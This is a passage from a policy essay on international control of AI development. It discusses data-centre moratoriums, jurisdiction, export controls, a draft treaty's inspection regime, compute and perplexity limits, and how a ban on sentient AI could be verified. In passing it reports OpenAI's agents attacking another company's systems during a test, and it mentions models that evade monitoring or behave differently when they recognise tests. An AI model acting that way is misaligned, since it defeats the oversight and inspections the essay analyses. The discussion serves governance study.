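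Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed an order on 14 July. According to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), it suspends most state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, until officials finish studying their effects. Facilities used mainly for research, education, manufacturing or medical care are exempt. A research exemption would be a serious gap in a ban on creating AI, since much of that work is research. Davis Polk suggested that clients consider whether a project could fit below the threshold or within an exemption, so some developers may be able to build without leaving the state.

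Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit on 3 August of every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) put total requests for power at about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, and attributed roughly 90 per cent of new requests to data centres. No project was to go forward until the audit was complete, and each had to disclose who owned and controlled it.

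Texas soon relaxed its pause. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported that the state's utility regulator let the grid operator keep processing projects during the audit. The operator aimed to file its report on 10 December, according to Utility Dive (2026). Rains (2026) reported in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* that environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data-centre permits by 18 November.

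There is no good evidence yet that the new limits in New York or Texas have driven projects abroad. The New Republic, an American magazine, argues that companies may turn to Latin America, where land is cheap and several new governments favour deregulation. But its main examples predate the limits. Google announced an $850 million data centre in Uruguay in 2024, and the developer CloudHQ announced a $4.8 billion campus in Mexico in September 2025. The article does not name any project that left either state because of the limits.

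New York is also a weak test because the largest data centres had not been going there, although developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of them to its grid (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*). Texas would be a better test, but its pause was short. A company that wanted to leave either state could also go to another American state before considering another country. Lawmakers in at least a dozen states had proposed moratoriums by July, with little success. Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had lost its mill.

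### Competition between governments

Maine's veto is a small example of a government weighing a limit against investment. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, examines this kind of choice at the international level. He treats regulation as a strategic contest in which governments use AI, privacy and intellectual-property rules to promote their own interests, while companies sometimes try to capture the rules.

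Lancieri argues that governments must trade off the risks of arbitrage and fragmentation. When countries have different rules, companies can move to the most lenient country. A government can respond by applying its own rules to everything its people use, but if many governments do this, the world market fragments. He expects countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, but thinks conflicting interests and high stakes will make wider agreement difficult and push governments towards isolation.

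Two countries can end up in an AI race even if both would prefer a joint ban. Suppose each would do best if it alone allowed AI development and worst if it alone banned it. Each then does better by allowing it, whatever the other decides, so both allow it.

Whether a country would keep a ban on sentient AI when others refused to join depends on what it thinks it would lose. A government might keep the ban if sentience had no commercial use, or if voters thought it plainly wrong to create a being that could suffer. It would be much more tempted to drop the ban if sentience came as a side effect of making models more capable, because it could then avoid sentience only by giving up the capability too.

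### The operators' home states

International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals, including companies, do in other countries. A government may therefore have some authority over a foreign data centre if a company from its own country runs it. Lawyers call this legal basis for authority a jurisdictional hook.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many foreign data centres the United States could reach in this way. They searched 193 countries and found 775 existing or planned projects across 123 of them, together worth about $360 billion. Their search ended in the third quarter of 2024 and left out data centres in the United States. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided its cloud services, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

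| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of their value | Share of AI projects | Share of their value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | almost none | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

They combined this with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Using investment as a stand-in for capacity, they added the American-operated share of the other 46 per cent and got 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76 per cent of the world total. The same calculation for AI data centres gives 80 per cent.

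These totals are very rough. The 54 per cent comes from a market research firm's count of hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, and doesn't cover all computing. Chinese projects are hard to find in public sources, so the estimate of the American share abroad may be too high. But the researchers could not identify the operator for 36 per cent of the projects by value. If American companies run the same share of those projects as of the others, about three quarters, the total would be nearer 88 per cent.

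A legal claim over an operator also does not guarantee control of it. Richardson and colleagues stress that the host country has its own claim, that companies may not cooperate, and that the two governments would probably have to negotiate. American and Chinese laws already require companies to hand over some data they hold abroad, but ordering a company to stop a customer's training run in another country would be a larger step. To comply, the operator would have to know what the customer was training.

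Judging by the dataset, this power is almost entirely American. Companies from outside the United States, China and the host country accounted for almost none of the total project value, so a ban by one European country would gain little from covering that country's companies abroad. The American share would not help if the United States had no ban. A host government could still enforce its own law against an American operator on its territory, but it could do nothing about data centres in the United States.

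### Chips and market access

The United States could use its control over chips to limit AI development in data centres that no American company runs. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had chip data. A country that offered developers lenient laws would still need these chips, and the United States can restrict their export.

The United States does not always want to restrict chip exports. In May 2025, according to Computer Weekly, it dropped export controls that had threatened Saudi Arabia's AI plans, and Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, agreed to ship 18,000 of them to the Saudi state investment fund, the first of several hundred thousand planned. Export controls are also an imprecise way to enforce a ban on one kind of AI, because they determine who gets chips but not what buyers train with them. If the controls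 are too strict for too long, buyers have more reason to develop substitutes.

Large markets give other governments some power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). A company that trains its model outside Europe must take these powers into account if it wants European customers.

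Restricting market access protects customers much better than it protects the AI. If a model is dangerous because of what people do with it, keeping it out of Europe protects Europeans to some extent. But a model that can suffer may be harmed during training, before anyone offers it for sale, and that harm is just as bad in another country. The EU's AI Act does not deal with sentience, and Article 2 generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market.

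A government could go further and exclude from its market any company that had created a forbidden system anywhere, even if the company never sold it. This would give large firms a strong reason to obey. It would have little effect on a state laboratory or a firm with no interest in that market. Officials would also need a way to find out what a company had trained abroad.

### Downloadable models

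All these powers work best while one company controls the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and modify the models. If one country bans training, its residents can still download a model trained lawfully elsewhere. To prevent this, the government would also have to ban possession or use, and enforce that ban against many people instead of a few companies.

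Publishing a model also weakens the government's control over operators and markets. A user who runs the model on his own computers has no cloud company supervising him, and a developer who gives it away has no local sales to lose. Modifying a published model usually takes far less computing than training one from the start, so the work may fit in a small facility that nobody would notice.

The number of copies also matters if a system might be sentient. If running the model produces feelings, each running copy might be a separate being that could suffer, in whatever country its user lives. But somebody has to train the original, and for the most capable models that takes a large data centre, many chips and a company or government able to pay for them. A limit on creation is easiest to enforce at that stage, because no government can recall the weights once people have copied them.

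## Inspecting AI development in other countries

The AI counterpart of the right of search would let foreign or international officials enter a data centre, examine its chips and find out what they are computing. This would be a larger concession than letting a foreign officer board a ship on the high seas, because a data centre is on a state's own territory. Even the treaty of 1862 kept each navy out of the other country's ports. No treaty yet allows such inspections of data centres, but researchers have drafted one that would.

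### A draft treaty

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they want governments to prevent its development, possibly for decades, until someone can show how to build it safely.

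The United States and China would lead the coalition. The main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The draft measures data centres in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Terms in the draft |
|---|---|
| Owning connected chips equal to more than 16 H100s | The state declares their location, number and serial numbers within 120 days and updates the list every 90 days |
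| Moving AI chips | The state gives 14 days' notice and waits for approval |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No oversight |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The developer submits its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve in writing |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
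| Further training of older models with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |

The draft's limits are strict enough to ban training that companies were already doing in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about three times the upper limit to train its V3 model.

Inspectors could check a declared data centre without grounds for suspicion. They could stay on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure the electricity and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The draft also presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The equipment clause similarly let a court infer slaving from water casks unless the owner could explain them.

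A member with "credible information about dangerous AI activities" could request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site. The coalition's Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve the request unanimously. The host country would then have 24 hours to open the site, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accusing and the accused country would have to approve the inspectors. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

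The unanimity rule leaves a large gap because the United States and China could each veto inspections of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting the two countries watch each other with satellites and other intelligence, and by offering asylum to whistleblowers. But knowing where to look would not give inspectors access, just as Britain's knowledge of New York's slavers had not given it the right to search them.

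Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a country that stayed out, though it could still rent monitored chips in member countries. If members had credible evidence that the country was trying to build superintelligence, they could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. The other members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression.

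That promise could not bind the country under attack. Scott and Marshall had both held that states could not impose a rule on a state that had refused it. Scher and colleagues rely instead on self-defence, arguing that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. If they are right about the danger, this is a better justification than Britain had in 1839 for seizing Portuguese slavers, which did not threaten Britain. Self-defence would not justify attacking a country over an AI system that could suffer but was harmless to others.

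The draft's own discussion of its inspection rules takes its precedents mainly from arms control and does not include these comparisons with the slave trade. The challenge inspections, for example, follow the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Secrets, armies and unequal power

A developer would have good reason to fear for its trade secrets, since it would have to show inspectors all the code and data for a medium-sized training run. To protect them, the draft would let the developer's government supervise and log the inspectors' access, and would bar inspectors from taking away data or storage devices. But the coalition's technical staff would also have to pass everything they learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, so a French company might reasonably worry that its methods would reach its competitors. Medium-sized runs could use only techniques from an approved list,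 so there would be fewer secret methods to steal, but the training data would still be valuable.

Armies and intelligence agencies would object to foreign inspectors more strongly than companies would. Scher and colleagues propose more automated monitoring at sensitive sites and less physical access for foreign inspectors. They concede that other members might find this unfair. This arrangement would also give a government that wanted to cheat an obvious place to do it, and they acknowledge that outside intelligence may not reveal what happens inside military facilities.

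The objection about dominance is harder to answer. The two council members could amend the treaty without any other member's consent, and their inspectors could stop a medium-sized training run in any member country. The draft's defence is that the United States and China already dominate AI, that a small council can act quickly, and that it could admit more members later. Other countries would gain supervised access to chips and protection from superintelligence.

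This may be realistic, but the slave-trade treaties at least gave weaker states equal rights on paper. The French deputies still turned against one of those treaties in 1842, and their successors would have more reason to object to this draft.

### Letting each state police its own developers

A government could avoid most of these difficulties by inspecting its own developers and letting other countries check only how well it did so. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Each government would enforce agreed standards at home, and members would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries. The International Civil Aviation Organization similarly audits how governments supervise their airlines.

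This resembles the joint cruising of 1842, but certification would add an outside auditor and a penalty for a government that neglected its share of the work. An auditor could find that a government had hired too few inspectors or never fined anyone. The auditor would be much less likely to find a secret project the government was protecting, since its records on every other project might be excellent.

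Scher and colleagues' draft treaty applies a version of national policing to research, because controlling only computing would leave developers free to improve their data and algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes the same point. Under the draft, each country would have an agency to tell researchers what was forbidden and punish those who did it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers from any member country, with someone from the researcher's own government present, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

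The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so governments could keep track of many of them. But a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice. Inspectors would also need a clear definition of forbidden research before they could question anyone, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* deliberately leaves that definition open.

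Companies could also admit inspectors voluntarily. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, committed his company to this in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed giving outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that they could examine how a company trains its models as well as test the finished product. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and asked governments to require the same of other leading developers. In his plan, agreement with authoritarian governments would come later, "to the extent this is possible".

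*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. Outside evaluators partly answer this objection, but only if the company cannot choose friendly ones or dismiss those who find problems. A law could prevent that within one country. But evaluators at Anthropic would still tell the American government nothing about training in China, nor would they give any foreign government the right to send its own.

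### What governments have offered

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
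- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The third aim comes closest to inspection, but the announcement does not specify who would appoint the experts, whether they could enter a data centre, or what would happen if a country refused to admit them. For now Britain is asking companies to be open and offering other countries help from its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

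Even companies that cooperated with inspectors would be hard to judge. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Experts could therefore confirm that a company was using the best available methods without knowing whether they were good enough.

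Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Britain has presented itself as an honest broker. Britain has less power over AI than it had over shipping in the 1820s, when it could at least offer to do most of the patrolling. Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese.

The United States has been openly hostile to international oversight of AI. *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, complained that too many international bodies had promoted burdensome rules or come under Chinese influence. That September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. Both statements came before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during a test and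 Amodei, among others, began to argue for slowing down. But letting Chinese officials into American data centres would still require a very large change of policy, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's approval.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for their treaty, and suggest taking smaller steps first to build trust. They also explain why neither leading country would want to stop alone. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

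### What an inspector could measure

Inspectors would need a visible sign of what was forbidden. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training, so they limit computing instead. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why this suited regulators. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, required scarce chips and a lot of energy, which officials could track. The amount of computing also gave a rough idea of how capable the model would be.

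The draft estimates that governments could readily locate a data centre with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000, but that the search might become quite difficult below 100. It leaves groups of up to 16 chips unmonitored because such a group would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

That margin would not last if methods kept improving. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, the same 16 chips could match the original two-year result in about 81 days (730 ÷ 9). This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as computing and lets officials lower the limits.

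In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that he published OpenAI's own figures, though this helped its competitors, because he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity has the advantage of reflecting better training methods, which a count of operations misses.

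Models read text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

−(1/*N*) × (ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*).

A lower number means better prediction. But companies divide text into tokens differently, and *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to −700 for each. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their scores are 0.70 and 0.56. The second model looks better only because its developer split the text into more tokens. Inspectors could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens.

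Other problems are harder to fix. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures in return, but argued that perplexity had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first problem is that a perplexity limit ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan compared several OpenAI models using an overall capability score. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining result, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.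 *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

Developers could also cheat a perplexity limit. Kaplan thought a company could very easily make its perplexity look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it might pass a limit meant to stop it. They still think a perplexity limit would be useful alongside other measures.

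Kaplan's last objection was that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

He also wanted developers to track how capable a finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are more closely related to the dangers than the number of chips is, but a foreign inspector would find them harder to check. The inspector would need to test the finished model at length and see how the company's researchers used it. The model might also behave differently during a test, and Pachocki expects future models to become better at recognising tests. Governments would therefore have to allow more intrusive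 inspections to get more accurate measurements.

A ban on sentient AI would be even harder to verify, because there is no agreed test for sentience. The amount of computing a model uses is a poor guide, since nobody knows whether larger models are more likely to feel anything. A model's own statements are little better, because it has learned from human writing to describe feelings and its developer can train it to claim or deny them. Some theories tie consciousness to particular ways of processing information, which an inspector might find in the software. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the machine's physical structure, so an inspector could not determine whether it was conscious from the software alone. Honest inspectors who held different theories could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

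Slaving equipment was a useful sign because naval officers had found it on ships with captives aboard, and nobody doubted that the captives could suffer. No AI system is accepted by everyone as sentient, so nobody can test a list of warning signs in the same way. Governments could still ban certain design features as a precaution, and inspectors could look for those in a developer's code. Such a ban would probably cover some systems that felt nothing and miss some that did. Inspectors might also have to check much smaller projects, because training a system able to suffer might take fewer than 10²² operations, the threshold at which the draft treaty's oversight of training begins.
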